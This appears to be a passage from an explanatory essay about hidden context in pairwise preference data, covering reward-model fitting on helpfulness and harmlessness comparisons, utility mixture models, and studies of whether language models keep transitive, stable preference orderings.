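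They then used real comparisons in which people had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. For each data set, they calculated the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' mean utilities. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without labelling the criterion for the reward model. The fitted variance rose because the combined data mixed two criteria, though people were no less certain about either.

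Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons with hidden context can't always recover the order of the options' average utilities. For example, if X is compared only with options worth 2 or less, raising the utility of its better state from 2 to 20 would barely change how often X is chosen, but would raise its average utility from 0.4 to 11.2.

It is less clear what the hidden context would be for a language model. When the model answers a fixed prompt immediately, only the sampling of the answer letter is random, so a mixture can only describe the probabilities. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the text can raise different considerations on different trials, and it could serve as the hidden context, as the classroom does for the adviser. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for topics in the reasoning as an independent check on their components.

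Their mixture draws a new component for every answer, so it offers no evidence that a language model keeps one ordering across several choices. Song and colleagues showed 12 language models their own ten most recent choices before each new question. The average number of combinations that satisfied weak transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, when it should have risen if the earlier choices had fixed one ordering. Those choices may have distracted the models in other ways, but the result does not support the idea that a conversation can select a stable ordering.

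Siththaranjan and colleagues' other version would suit the disputed cases well. It replaces the normal distribution with a separate probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values, so an outcome's distribution can have one broad hump or two narrow ones. Fitting it to a language model's choices over every pair could show which of these shapes Denver's distribution has.
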